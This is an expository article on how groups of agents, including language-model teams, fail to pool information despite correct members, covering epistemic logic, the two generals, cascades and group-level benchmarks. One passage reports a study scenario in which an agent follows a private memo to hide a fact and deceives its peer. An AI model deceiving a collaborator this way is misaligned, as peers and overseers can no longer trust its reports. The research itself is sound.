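# How groups of agents fail to communicate when every member behaves correctly

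## What does it mean for a group to fail when its members behave correctly?

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that exchange messages or share an environment while they work on linked tasks. An agent here is any program or person that receives information, sends messages and acts. In recent work it is usually a language model with its own instructions and record of the conversation. Such a system can fail even when every member does its part properly. One way this happens is through communication, when the agents together hold every fact the task needs but never bring those facts together where anyone could use them.

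Suppose three monitoring agents each watch the load on one machine. Each must report its load to a central program if the load is above 10, and the program sounds an alarm if the reported loads sum to more than 25. One day, all three loads are 9. The total is 27, so the alarm should sound. But no load is above 10, so no agent reports and the alarm doesn't sound.

Each report in this story is a message. The protocol is the set of rules for who may send what to whom, when, and how the group decides. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), a founding paper on knowledge in computer networks, defines a protocol more narrowly, as a function from an agent's history (what it started with, plus the messages it has sent and received) to the messages it sends next. For a monitor, this function is very simple. The central program is a coordinator, an agent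 that receives the reports and acts for the whole group. Facts that every member has from the start, such as the reporting rule for the three monitors, are shared information, and each monitor's own reading is private information.

"Knowing" has a technical sense in this literature that applies to simple programs as well as to people. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that would have left the agent with the same history. The first monitor's history contains only its own 9, so it cannot rule out loads of (9, 0, 0) or (9, 50, 50), and it does not know that the total exceeds 25. Neither do the other two. The three histories combined, however, rule out everything except (9, 9, 9). The group therefore has what Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge that the total exceeds 25, meaning that someone who knew everything each member knows would know it. This is the weakest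 state in their hierarchy. The strongest is common knowledge, where everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Agents can move a fact up from the bottom of that hierarchy by talking. *Learning What Others Know* (2021), a paper in the logic of knowledge, describes the simplest way, in which the agents "resolve" their distributed knowledge into actual knowledge by sharing all their information. The monitors' protocol never requires them to share everything they know.

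*Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) analyzes when a missing message carries information. If a reliable sender must send a message whenever some condition fails, the receiver can infer from silence that the condition holds. A central program that has the monitors' rule can therefore infer from silence that each of the three loads is at most 10, and that the total is at most 30. But it needed to establish that the total was at most 25. If loads are whole numbers, 1,331 combinations produce complete silence, and in 35 of them the total is above 25. The central program has the same history in all 1,331, so it cannot determine whether the total is above 25.

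People write such a rule mostly to save messages. Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi studied the general problem in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, where a coordinator must raise an alert when a sum of scattered values passes a threshold. They had in mind battery-powered sensors, which use most of their power on radio. One procedure they describe divides the remaining room below the threshold equally among the observers, and each signals when it has used up its share. For three monitors and a limit of 25, the share is 8⅓, so the total is safe if no monitor reports. But lowering the reporting threshold is not enough by itself. With loads of 8, 8 and 10, the total is 26, but only one monitor reports and the central program computes a sum of 10. When it receives that report, it has to find out the other monitors' loads. The alarm rule must account for the loads that the reporting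 rule leaves unreported, and in the example it does not.

The monitors' case is a group-level failure, meaning that the group missed an outcome that its members' combined information and abilities would have allowed. Safety engineers know this pattern well. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) lists interactions among components "that are all independently working as designed" as one of the growing causes of industrial losses. An earlier Leveson paper, *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, calls accidents that arise this way "system accidents". *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, makes the same point about language-model agents: "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

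### Three standards of correctness

Whether the monitors "behaved correctly" depends on the standard, and writers on the subject do not all use the same one.

Rule-following is the simplest standard of correct behaviour. An agent meets it by doing what its instructions prescribe, which an observer can check against a log. Goren and Moses use a standard of this kind. In their model, a process follows the protocol exactly until it crashes, and then sends nothing. All three monitors meet the standard, and so does the central program. But meeting it is little evidence that the rule was good. Leveson argues that software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it, and that most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements.

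A more demanding standard is whether the agent responds reasonably to what it knows. Whether an agent meets this standard depends on details that the story left out. A monitor that knows only its own instruction, and not that anyone is adding up the loads, acts reasonably by staying quiet at 9. But suppose the monitor is a language model that can send any message, and that it also knows the alarm threshold and the number of machines. Its load of 9 is more than a third of 25, so if the other machines carry about as much, the system is overloaded, and the monitor could find out by asking one short question. Staying quiet still follows the rule but no longer looks reasonable, and sending a warning would be sensible even though it breaks the rule. The central program acts less reasonably than the monitors, at least if it knows their rule, because it treats a missing report as a load of 0 when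 it can infer only that the load is at most 10.

What counts as reasonable is open to argument. In *The Independence Thesis*, the philosophers Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks set out four criteria for rational inquiry and prove that, under these criteria, rational individuals can form irrational groups and rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. Anyone who calls a member "rational" should therefore state the criterion they are using.

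Another standard is competence, which means that an agent could solve the task alone if it had all the facts. A capable language model that has the three loads and the limit of 25 can work out that the alarm should sound. A simple sensor that can only compare one number with 10 cannot, even though it follows its rule perfectly. A competent agent can still behave badly in a group, for instance by ignoring every message. Competence is easy to test, and establishing it rules out the explanation that the member was incapable of solving the task. But an agent that can add up facts on a page may still be poor at asking for facts it lacks, or at judging which of its own facts another agent needs.

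Every member of the example can pass on all three counts, but only if all four agents can do the sum, the monitors do not have the alarm rule, and the central program does not have the reporting rule. Each agent then acts reasonably given what it has, and the mismatch is between two rules that somebody wrote. Whether the designer is therefore to blame is a separate question.

### Failures that look similar

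If one monitor had crashed, the central program would have received exactly what it received before, so a silent overload looks much the same from the outside whatever caused it. Goren and Moses show that when senders can crash, silence supports only the weaker inference that either the condition holds or something has failed. Redundancy makes silence conclusive again if at most *f* agents can crash and *f* + 1 agents, all of them silent, would each have sent a message about the same fact. The three monitors lack this redundancy because only one of them observes each load. In the original example, though, no monitor crashed, so there was no faulty monitor to repair.

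Dishonesty is harder to distinguish from correct behaviour if the only test is whether an agent follows its rules. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act for different people or organisations. In one family of scenarios, an agent receives a private memo telling it to cover up a fact while a peer holds the only evidence. An agent that obeys the memo follows its instructions perfectly but deceives its peer. When the parties want opposite things, the group may have no shared goal to fail at, so Shekkizhar and colleagues judge each agent by how well it serves the interests of the party it represents. A group's failure despite correct members is most puzzling when everyone wants the same result, as the monitors and the central program do.

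A broken channel is also a different kind of failure. Halpern and Moses discuss two generals who must attack together and can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. If the enemy captures the messenger, the channel has failed and the generals are not to blame. (The generals still cannot coordinate even if the messenger gets through every time, but that result belongs with the proofs about common knowledge.) No message between the monitors and the central program was lost, because none was sent.

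Finally, the task may be too hard for anyone. If the right decision depended on tomorrow's load, which no monitor has measured, pooling every reading would not help, and the group would have failed at forecasting. The competence standard helps identify such cases. If an agent that has all the facts still gets the answer wrong, the group's wrong answer is weak evidence of a communication failure.

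### Where communication can fail

Things can go wrong at four points between a private fact and a good group decision. The monitors illustrate only the first, in which the holder never sends the fact. Shekkizhar and colleagues categorize a similar failure as the "silent lead", in which an agent has a full directory of its peers but contacts none of them. In a related category, an agent records a file as "not provided" when a peer it never asked has it.

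Next, the holder may send the fact and the receiver may misunderstand it. Suppose a monitor does send "9", and the central program takes this for the number of the machine. With rigid message formats, a programmer can rule out this mistake. With free text, it can be hard to tell whether a fact was unsent or misunderstood. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives an example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes on an accurate account of the request, which does not mention the departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right and which nothing in the request contradicts. The contractor gets a business-class seat from the wrong airport.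 The sender omitted a fact, but the receiver caused the damage by guessing instead of asking.

A group can also fail by not combining facts that arrived intact. For example, a central program that held all three readings but compared each one separately with 25 would find nothing wrong. Combining received facts into one answer is called integration, and it is a separate task from obtaining them. In the scheme of Shekkizhar and colleagues, integration failures cover two categories. In one, an agent asks its peers for help but does not combine their replies. In the other, an agent never draws the conclusion that its own record already supports.

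Finally, an agent may draw the right conclusion but not act on it. The central program computes 27 and writes it to a log, but doesn't trigger the alarm. The matching category covers agents that notice a contradiction between two claims and file their reports anyway.

The order matters because an early failure hides the later ones. If no monitor ever reports, nobody can tell whether the central program would have added correctly, and a better reporting rule may expose a second fault. Failures to send are also easier to detect, because a transcript shows whether an agent sent a fact. An observer often has to infer from the answer whether the receiver misread the fact, or read it properly but failed to combine it with others.

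Some of what people call communication failure does not fit this account. Reid and colleagues (2026) include among their examples a sender that passes on incorrect information, which is a member's error by most standards. They also describe a gradual drift, in which agents that keep adapting to one another let their shared vocabulary and conventions move away from the facts, "even as each agent reasons validly on what it holds". The members may understand one another perfectly in that case. The fault lies in how their common language relates to the world, which none of the four places captures very well.

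### Why language-model teams made the question practical

Halpern and Moses wrote about processors in a network, where a designer could specify every message in advance. Teams of language models have much in common with such networks. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists four shared properties: each agent works from its own local context, agents coordinate by passing messages, several work at once, and any of them may err. The differences it notes make the problem worse. Language models mostly write to one another in ordinary prose, which can be ambiguous, and their errors are often errors of meaning, whereas older theory assumed well-defined faults such as a crash. A programmer can list the 35 silent overloads of the three monitors in advance and fix the rule, but nobody can list all the ways one language model might phrase a request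 and another might read it.

Working systems vary in how exposed they are to these failures. Reid and colleagues consulted companies for their 2026 report and found none that had deliberately connected different agents across business functions through explicit protocols. Systems designed for agents to coordinate were rare. The main exception was coding tools, which already start several worker agents in parallel under one that delegates. Agents working for different employees could also encounter one another through shared documents, calendars and code. Many customer-facing systems, by contrast, kept only one agent active at a time and handed over the entire original context with the task, which makes it unlikely that a fact will be lost.

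## Can it be proved that correct members are not enough?

A designer who noticed the trouble with the three monitors could fix it by changing a rule, but some problems have no such fix. Computer scientists have proved that no set of rules solves a problem about two generals, even if every message happens to arrive. Economists have studied two other problems that a better rule would solve, but perfectly rational members fail without it.

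### Two generals and one messenger

Jim Gray formalized the generals' problem in 1978. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) call it the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. They win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. In Halpern and Moses's version, the messenger happens to get through every time.

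General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and B receives it. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that the message arrived. A will not attack until B confirms, because B would stay put without the message. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives, but B cannot tell whether A has it and knows that A will not move without it. Each further acknowledgement that arrives confirms receipt of the previous one, but its sender cannot tell whether it arrived.

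| Deliveries so far | What the receiver now knows | What the sender cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A to B) | B knows the plan | whether B knows the plan |
| 2 (B to A) | A knows that B knows the plan | whether A knows that |
| 3 (A to B) | B knows that A knows that B knows the plan | whether B knows that |

No number of delivered messages is enough to let the generals attack safely. To prove this, suppose that some rule did let them, and take the smallest number of deliveries after which they could attack. It can't be zero, because then B would never have heard of the attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. Since the rule is safe, the receiver would then have to attack too. One delivery fewer would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

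Halpern and Moses explain the result through common knowledge. In their notation, E(φ) means that everyone in the group knows the fact φ, E²(φ) means that everyone knows E(φ), and so on. Common knowledge, C(φ), requires every statement in this infinite series to be true.

A finite level is enough for some tasks. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Both know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows it. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second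 time. Without the announcement they would say no forever. It told them nothing new about the mud, but it let each know that the other knew at least one child was muddy. E² is enough with two muddy children, and E*ᵏ* is enough with *k*.

The generals need the whole series. Halpern and Moses prove this for generals who follow a fixed rule, so that what each one does depends only on that general's history and clock. Suppose both are attacking. In every situation that A cannot tell apart from the actual one, A has the same history and so attacks. The rule is correct, so B attacks in those situations too, and A therefore knows that both are attacking. The same reasoning applies to B, so whenever the generals attack, both know it. They attack in every situation that either considers possible, so each also knows that the other knows it, and so on up the series.

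Their other theorem is that an unreliable channel cannot create common knowledge. It assumes that at any moment it is possible that no message will arrive from then on, and that an agent that receives nothing cannot rule out that all its own messages have failed. Suppose two nights are the same except that the last message delivered on the first is lost on the second. The sender of that message has the same history on both nights. If a fact is common knowledge, every member knows that it is, so any one member's history determines whether the group has it. The two nights therefore have the same common knowledge. Removing deliveries one by one in this way leads to a night with no deliveries, on which, by assumption, nobody attacks. An attack can therefore never become common knowledge, and the only correct rules are those under which neither general ever attacks.

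This result is harsher than the silent alarm. After the first delivery, the two generals already have distributed knowledge that both sides know the plan. Each general also acts properly by staying put, because neither may risk attacking alone. In distributed computing, the agents are processes that run a protocol given to them by a designer, as Halpern (2018) points out in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*. The designer isn't to blame either, because the proof covers every fixed rule that a designer could write.

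*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) argues that the need for simultaneity, rather than the infinite definition of common knowledge, causes the difficulty. If each agent can be in only finitely many states, as in any real machine, common knowledge amounts to E*ᵏ* for some large *k*, and the generals still cannot reach it. A fact can become common knowledge only if every member's state changes at the same moment. Suppose Alice's messages always reach Bob, but take anywhere between no time and one second. If she sends one without a time on it, each further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another second, so they never complete the series. The same is true if the delay is at most a nanosecond. But if they share a clock and Alice writes the sending time on the message, the fact that she sent it becomes common knowledge one second later.

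Timing in practical systems is always somewhat uncertain, so strictly speaking no new fact ever becomes common knowledge in them. Yet people and databases coordinate all the time. Fagin and colleagues offer two ways to resolve this paradox. One is to model time more coarsely, in minutes for example, if the task does not depend on finer differences. The other is to accept imperfect coordination. If every message arrives within one second, A can send "attack" and attack at once, and B can attack on receiving it, so the two attacks are at most a second apart. If messages always arrive but with no limit on the delay, the same rule ensures that B attacks eventually.

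Neither of these weaker goals helps the original generals, because their messages may never arrive. Halpern and Moses show that in that case no rule can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. The generals can still have a high probability of attacking together, though how high depends on what causes the losses. If each messenger independently has a one-in-ten chance of capture, a general who sends five with the same order and then attacks has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking alone.

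An enemy who chooses which messengers to capture is much harder to deal with. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyze a randomized procedure for this case, which Varghese and Lynch published in 1996. Each general starts with a vote for or against attacking. If either vote is against, neither may attack. If both votes are in favour and every message arrives, both must attack. The generals exchange messages for *R* rounds. At the start, one of them rolls an *R*-sided die and includes the result, called the key, in every message. Each general also keeps a count, called an information level, which is 0 until the general hears from the other and after that is one more than the highest level the other has reported. At the end, a general attacks if both votes were in favour and the general's level is at least as high as the key.

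Suppose there are ten rounds, and all messages arrive for the first six, then one more reaches B, and then nothing gets through. A finishes at level 6 and B at level 7. If the key is 6 or less, both attack, and if it is 8 or more, neither does. They disagree only if the key is exactly 7, which happens one time in ten. No other pattern of losses makes disagreement more likely, because the two levels never differ by more than one. This limit holds only if the enemy chooses the losses without seeing the key, since an enemy who knew it could stop the messages when only one level had reached the key.

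In general the risk of disagreement is 1/*R*. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no procedure can do better against the worst pattern of losses; the original analysis had ruled out only risks below 1/(*R* + 1). In their proof, ε is the largest risk that a procedure allows. If every message arrives, a general at level *R* must attack with probability 1. That general cannot rule out that the other one missed the last message and is at level *R* − 1. Their probabilities of attacking can differ by at most ε, so a general at level *R* − 1 attacks with probability at least 1 − ε. That general cannot rule out a partner at level *R* − 2, who must therefore attack with probability at least 1 − 2ε, and so on. After *R* steps, the argument reaches a general who has heard nothing and so must not attack, because the other vote may have been against. The probability has then fallen from 1 to 0 in *R* steps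 of at most ε each, so ε must be at least 1/*R*.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also show that the levels measure nested knowledge. A general at level 1 knows both votes, one at level 2 knows that everyone knows them, and so on. More rounds deepen this knowledge, but slowly. Cutting the risk to 1% against this enemy takes 100 rounds. If the generals know that at least one message gets through in every round, the lower bound on the risk drops to a constant times 3⁻*ᴿ*, so the risk could fall much faster.

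### Honest opinions that carry no information

Rational agents can also fail over a perfect channel if they use it to exchange opinions instead of evidence. Suppose two agents each see one fair random bit, 0 or 1, and want to estimate the chance that the two bits match. The agent that sees a 1 reasons that the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it says 1/2. It would have said the same after seeing a 0, so the other agent learns nothing from the answer and also says 1/2. Repeating the exchange doesn't change either estimate. If either agent had sent its bit instead, the other would have known whether the bits matched.

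The two agents agree completely, and it is common knowledge that they agree. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents who start from the same probabilities cannot have different opinions about an event if those opinions are common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that if there are finitely many possibilities, the agents will reach the same opinion by repeatedly stating and revising their opinions. But it also showed that this shared opinion may differ from the one they would have reached by exchanging their information directly.

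Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, describe how agents revise their opinions. Each agent starts with a set of states of the world that it cannot tell apart. Its opinion is the share of that set's probability in which the event is true. On hearing an opinion, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have given a different number. The two bits have four equally likely states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. An agent that sees a 0 as the first bit is left with 00 and 01, and one that sees a 1 is left with 10 and 11. In either case, the bits match in one of the two remaining states. The speaker therefore says 1/2 in all four states, and the listener can rule out none. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) restates a theorem that the process settles in fewer steps than the total number of cells into which the agents' information divides the states.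 Each agent's bit divides the states into two cells, making four in total, so the agents must settle in fewer than four steps, and in this case their opinions never change.

The agreement theorem requires the opinions to be common knowledge, and the generals' problem showed that uncertain timing can prevent this. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) changes the definition of common knowledge so that it compares what one agent knows at one event with what the other knows at another event, instead of requiring both to know at the same instant. Under this definition, the opinions become common knowledge despite the delays and must still coincide, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

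*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) proves that agents who nearly agree are also nearly right, however little they have told each other, if their evidence meets a certain condition. A piece of evidence must be worth less to someone who already has the other piece, and this must stay true whatever the agents have revealed about their evidence so far. Two agents who have read the same thermometer meet this condition, but two who each hold half of a password do not. The condition also fails in the paper's two-bit example, which is almost the same as the earlier one and has the agents estimate whether the bits differ. With no bits, the best estimate is 1/2 and its squared error is 1/4. One bit leaves the error at 1/4 and the second brings it down to 0, so the second bit is worth more than the first. Information theorists call this synergy,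 here meaning information that the pair has and neither member has alone.

Discussion can also reveal only part of what a group's members know. *A Note on Prediction Markets* (2017) gives an example in which two forecasters each see one number, and the sign of the quantity they want to predict depends on the signs of both numbers. Exchanging forecasts reveals how large their numbers are but not whether they are positive or negative. The forecasters settle on an even mixture of two possibilities, although pooling the numbers would have shown which one was correct. Such a group's agreement would be easy to mistake for the best available answer.

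Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such examples are rare, in the sense that with probability 1 a single step of the exchange leads to the same opinion as pooling the information. The two-bit example shows why, since it depends on the bits being exactly fair. If the second agent's bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the first agent says 0.6 after seeing a 1 and 0.4 after seeing a 0, and the second agent can work out the first bit from the number. But this requires precise numbers and a listener who knows how to decode them. If the probability were 0.501, the first agent would say 0.501 or 0.499, and if it rounded to the nearest percent, it would say 50% either way. We can therefore conclude little from the result about groups whose members report "likely", a round number, or just an answer.

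An observer also can't tell from the stated opinions alone whether they convey any information. In one example in *Rational Dialogues*, two agents take turns saying 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, and then both say 3/4. The first 1/4 reveals nothing, but each later one rules out some states in which the speaker would have been certain, until enough are ruled out to change the answer to 3/4. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that two rational agents could produce any finite series of opinions in this way, except one in which an agent says 0 or 1 and the other does not agree at once. The two agents with fair bits also repeat the same opinions, but theirs never change.

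Exchanging evidence avoids the problem but can require much more communication. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents can agree within a margin ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, no matter how much each of them knows. Estimating the right answer usually takes much more communication. If each agent holds *n* bits of information and the answer is a random function of all of them, getting within even 1/10 of it takes on the order of *n* bits. Agreement takes less partly because the agents don't have to be right. As Aaronson observes, two agents who ignored their evidence and both said 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages. In the two-bit task, sending the evidence takes only one bit, so the agents have no reason to send opinions instead. Two experts with decades of reading can't send everything they know, so they have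 to choose which facts to pass on.

### Choices that stop revealing anything

Suppose now that the agents do not talk and can only watch each other's choices. One of two options, X and Y, is right, and at the start each is equally likely. The agents choose in turn. Each gets a private signal that points to the right option with probability *p* = 2/3, independently of the other signals. It also sees all earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. Each agent picks the option more likely to be right on this evidence, and flips a coin if the two are equally likely.

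The first agent follows its signal and chooses, say, X. The second agent also chooses X if its own signal points to X. If its signal points to Y, the two signals cancel out and it flips a coin. Suppose the second agent chooses X and the third agent then gets a signal for Y.

The third agent weighs the two choices against its own signal. The first choice reveals a signal for X, which favours X by 2 to 1. The second choice is weaker evidence because it may have come from the coin. The second agent chooses X with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 if X is right, and 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 if Y is right, so its choice favours X by only 5 to 4. Together the two choices favour X by 5 to 2. The third agent's own signal favours Y by 2 to 1, which leaves odds of 5 to 4 for X, so it chooses X. It would also have chosen X with a signal for X, so its choice reveals nothing about its signal. The fourth agent knows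 this, so it faces the same odds of 5 to 2 and also chooses X, as does every agent after it.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this an informational cascade, the point at which an individual does best to follow those ahead and disregard its own information. Abhijit Banerjee had published *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* two months earlier. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the thirty years of theory that followed.

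The chance of a wrong cascade is easy to work out, because the agents can be taken in pairs. If the first two choose differently, the second must have had a contrary signal. The two signals cancel, and the third agent is in the same position as the first. If they choose alike, a cascade begins. Both choose wrongly if the first signal is wrong and the second agent either has a wrong signal too or has a right one and loses the coin flip. The probability of this is

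(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/2] = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2,

which is 2/9 for *p* = 2/3. The chance that the two choose differently is *p*(1 − *p*), also 2/9, and in that case the process starts again. The chance that the line ends up in a wrong cascade is therefore

[(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2] / [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)] = (2/9)/(7/9) = 2/7,

or about 29%. A longer line does not help. After ten agents, the chance that no cascade has begun is already about 1 in 1,800, and once one has begun, later agents add nothing.

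A single agent relying only on its own signal would be wrong a third of the time, so an endless line of rational agents does only slightly better. It does worse than three agents that pool their signals and take the majority, which is wrong 7 times in 27, or about 26%. The majority of 101 signals is wrong less than once in a thousand times. The agents in the line receive more signals than that, but most of those signals never affect anyone's choice.

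The cascade starts because the agents see only each other's choices, which are too coarse to convey the evidence behind them. If each agent instead announced how likely it thought X was, the cascade would never start. The first agent would say 2/3 or 1/3, which would reveal its signal. Each later signal would double or halve the odds, so everyone could infer it, and the last agent's opinion would reflect every signal in the line. Sharing opinions works here but was useless for the two bits, because each signal is evidence about the answer by itself, while one bit is uninformative without the other. Whether agents can safely exchange conclusions therefore depends on the task as well as the protocol.

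Cascades are also fragile, which Bikhchandani and colleagues used to explain why fashions can collapse suddenly. The public evidence never gets stronger than 5 to 2, however many agents join, because it comes only from the first two choices. A thousand identical choices may therefore be much weaker evidence than they look. If one follower published a contrary signal, the odds would fall to 5 to 4, and the next agent with a contrary signal would act on it.

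One can object that the agents in the line are not behaving correctly. The third agent could follow its contrary signal, which would lower its chance of being right only from 5/9 to 4/9 and would give everyone behind it new information. Joining the cascade is reasonable if each agent wants only to be right itself. If all of them care about how well the whole line does, it may not be, and agents early in the line should sometimes act on their own signals to help the others. For teams whose members share a goal, the cascade is therefore weaker evidence than the generals' problem that correct members are not enough, because the two generals want exactly the same thing and still can't get it.

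### Possibility and frequency

The independence thesis of Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks holds that individual rationality is neither sufficient nor necessary for group rationality. Their proofs use a different model, but a line of guessers can illustrate both claims. When rational guessers learn from one another, the group goes wrong two times in seven. If 101 stubborn guessers replace them, each ignoring everyone else and following their own signal, each is right 67% of the time, compared with 71% for a rational guesser late in the line. But an outsider who takes the majority of their choices will almost never be wrong. Ignoring the others is bad reasoning for each guesser, but it keeps their choices informative. The group benefits only if somebody counts those choices at the end, so stubbornness is not good for groups in general.

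The proofs show that a group can miss what its combined information would have allowed, even when its members follow their rules, reason perfectly, are honest and want the same result. They show little about how often this happens. Only the 1982 result that opinions almost always convey the evidence addresses frequency. It suggests that such failures are rare, but it assumes agents that state exact probabilities and know precisely how each other's information arises. The worst case for the generals assumes an enemy who picks the most damaging pattern of losses, and few computer networks face such an enemy.

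The models also have to fit the case. Neill notes in *Cascade Effects* that people have used informational cascades to explain investment, fashions, fads and cultural change, but that the model clearly suits only some of these. It fits well with a 1997 laboratory experiment by Anderson and Holt, in which people guessed in turn which urn a ball had come from. The question had a right answer, and each person had limited evidence that was known to the experimenter. A fashion has no right answer in the same sense, and people may follow it just to fit in.

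Teams of language models have an advantage over the agents in the proofs, because they can usually write out their evidence in full. They need to exchange bare opinions or choices only if the protocol collects nothing but votes or confidence scores. But they do not calculate odds the way the third agent in the line does. Their conformity may look just like a cascade in a transcript even though no member has a good reason to follow the others. If so, the members are at fault, and the theorem about rational agents does not apply.

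## How is a communication failure measured at the level of the group?

In the proofs, an observer knows exactly what each agent knows. An experimenter studying a team of language models usually has only a transcript and a score, and the score alone doesn't show where a failure occurred. Suppose three teams each answer 35% of their questions correctly. The members of the first team never mention their private information. The members of the second state every fact but combine the facts wrongly. The third team's questions are so hard that an agent with all the facts would also get only 35% right, so better communication would not help. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare the score with something or look more closely at how the members' behaviour fits together.

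### Comparing the group with one informed agent

The usual comparison is with a single agent that receives every fact the group holds. Its score is the full-information baseline. Suppose four agents with different private information are right 20% of the time before any discussion and 35% of the time after it, while a single agent with all the facts is right 80% of the time. Three measures follow from these scores:

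- Coordination gap = baseline − score after discussion = 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45
- Recovered share = (score after − score before) / (baseline − score before) = 0.15/0.60 = 0.25
- Relative coordination cost = 1 − score after / baseline = 1 − 0.35/0.80 ≈ 0.56

The group solves 45 fewer tasks in every 100 than an informed agent would, a loss of 56% relative to that agent's score. Discussion brought a quarter of the possible improvement, and this recovered share is the only one of the three measures that depends on how the members scored before they talked. If they had already scored the group's final 0.35 before talking, the gap and the relative loss would be the same, but the recovered share would be zero.

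*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports all three scores for its benchmark, HiddenBench, and counts a model as strong at collective reasoning only if its recovered share exceeds 0.4 and its baseline exceeds 0.8. The relative cost comes from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where up to 100 agents each hold part of the input to a computation. On the simplest of these tasks, as the input grows from two agents' worth to 100, one model's single-agent score falls from 96.7% to 20% and the group's score falls from 82% to 10%. Coordination therefore improves as measured by the coordination gap, which shrinks from about 15 points to 10, but worsens as measured by the relative cost, which rises from 15% to 50%.

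Those figures also show that the baseline can be a poor standard for comparison. People often split work among agents because no single agent can handle all of it. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that read different files because the whole repository would not fit in one model's context. It adds that even if one agent could send everything it saw, the receiver might not be able to turn it into a correct answer. In such cases nobody could deploy the all-knowing agent, so the coordination gap includes losses that better communication would not remove.

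Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, avoid part of this problem by using puzzles that a single agent with all the facts should usually be able to solve. They split 32 kinds of puzzle into two partial views, neither sufficient alone, and had two copies of the same model solve them by conversation. The single agent received the whole puzzle and one chance to revise its answer, since a conversation gives each agent several passes at the problem. The gap between the pair's performance and the single agent's should then mostly reflect the difficulty of coordinating rather than the difficulty of the puzzles. This works for small puzzles and pairs of agents, but it leaves open what happens with a repository that is too large to read.

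The single-agent baseline can also be too low. Sun and colleagues prove that the gap cannot be negative if the single agent makes the best possible use of the facts, but real models fall short of this, and in a few cases the pair did better than the single agent. A gap near zero may therefore mean that the group communicates well or that the single agent is weak.

All of these measures depend on how the experimenter turns several answers into one score. Suppose three of the four agents are right in every run. The average rule, which takes the proportion of correct agents, gives 0.75. The majority rule gives 1, and the unanimity rule gives 0. With a baseline of 0.80, the coordination gap would be 0.05, −0.20 or 0.80, respectively.

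The average and majority rules also gave different results in practice when Li and colleagues told agents to be very argumentative. The average score was 0.258, but the majority score was zero. This would happen if about one agent in four was right each time and the others never adopted its answer.

The rule for scoring a group should match how the group will act. If it votes, the score should depend on the majority answer. If every agent acts on its own answer and one mistake spoils the result, as with the two generals, the group should count as correct only when every agent is correct. The baseline must then use the same stricter rule. Four fully informed agents that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would all be right in only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of runs, even with no communication failure. Comparing a unanimous score of 0.35 with 0.80 would therefore mistake a loss mostly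 due to the stricter rule for a coordination failure.

### Comparing the group with its members

An experimenter can also compare the group with its own members, which is natural when they differ in ability more than in information. Organisational psychologists say that a team has weak synergy if it beats its average member and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best one. Synergy here means performance. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, turn the stronger standard into a measure, the relative synergy gap:

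(best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

If four members score 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50 alone and the team scores 0.72, the team beats the members' average of 0.65 but scores 20% below its best member. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of four different models that discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, though they generally did at least as well as the average member.

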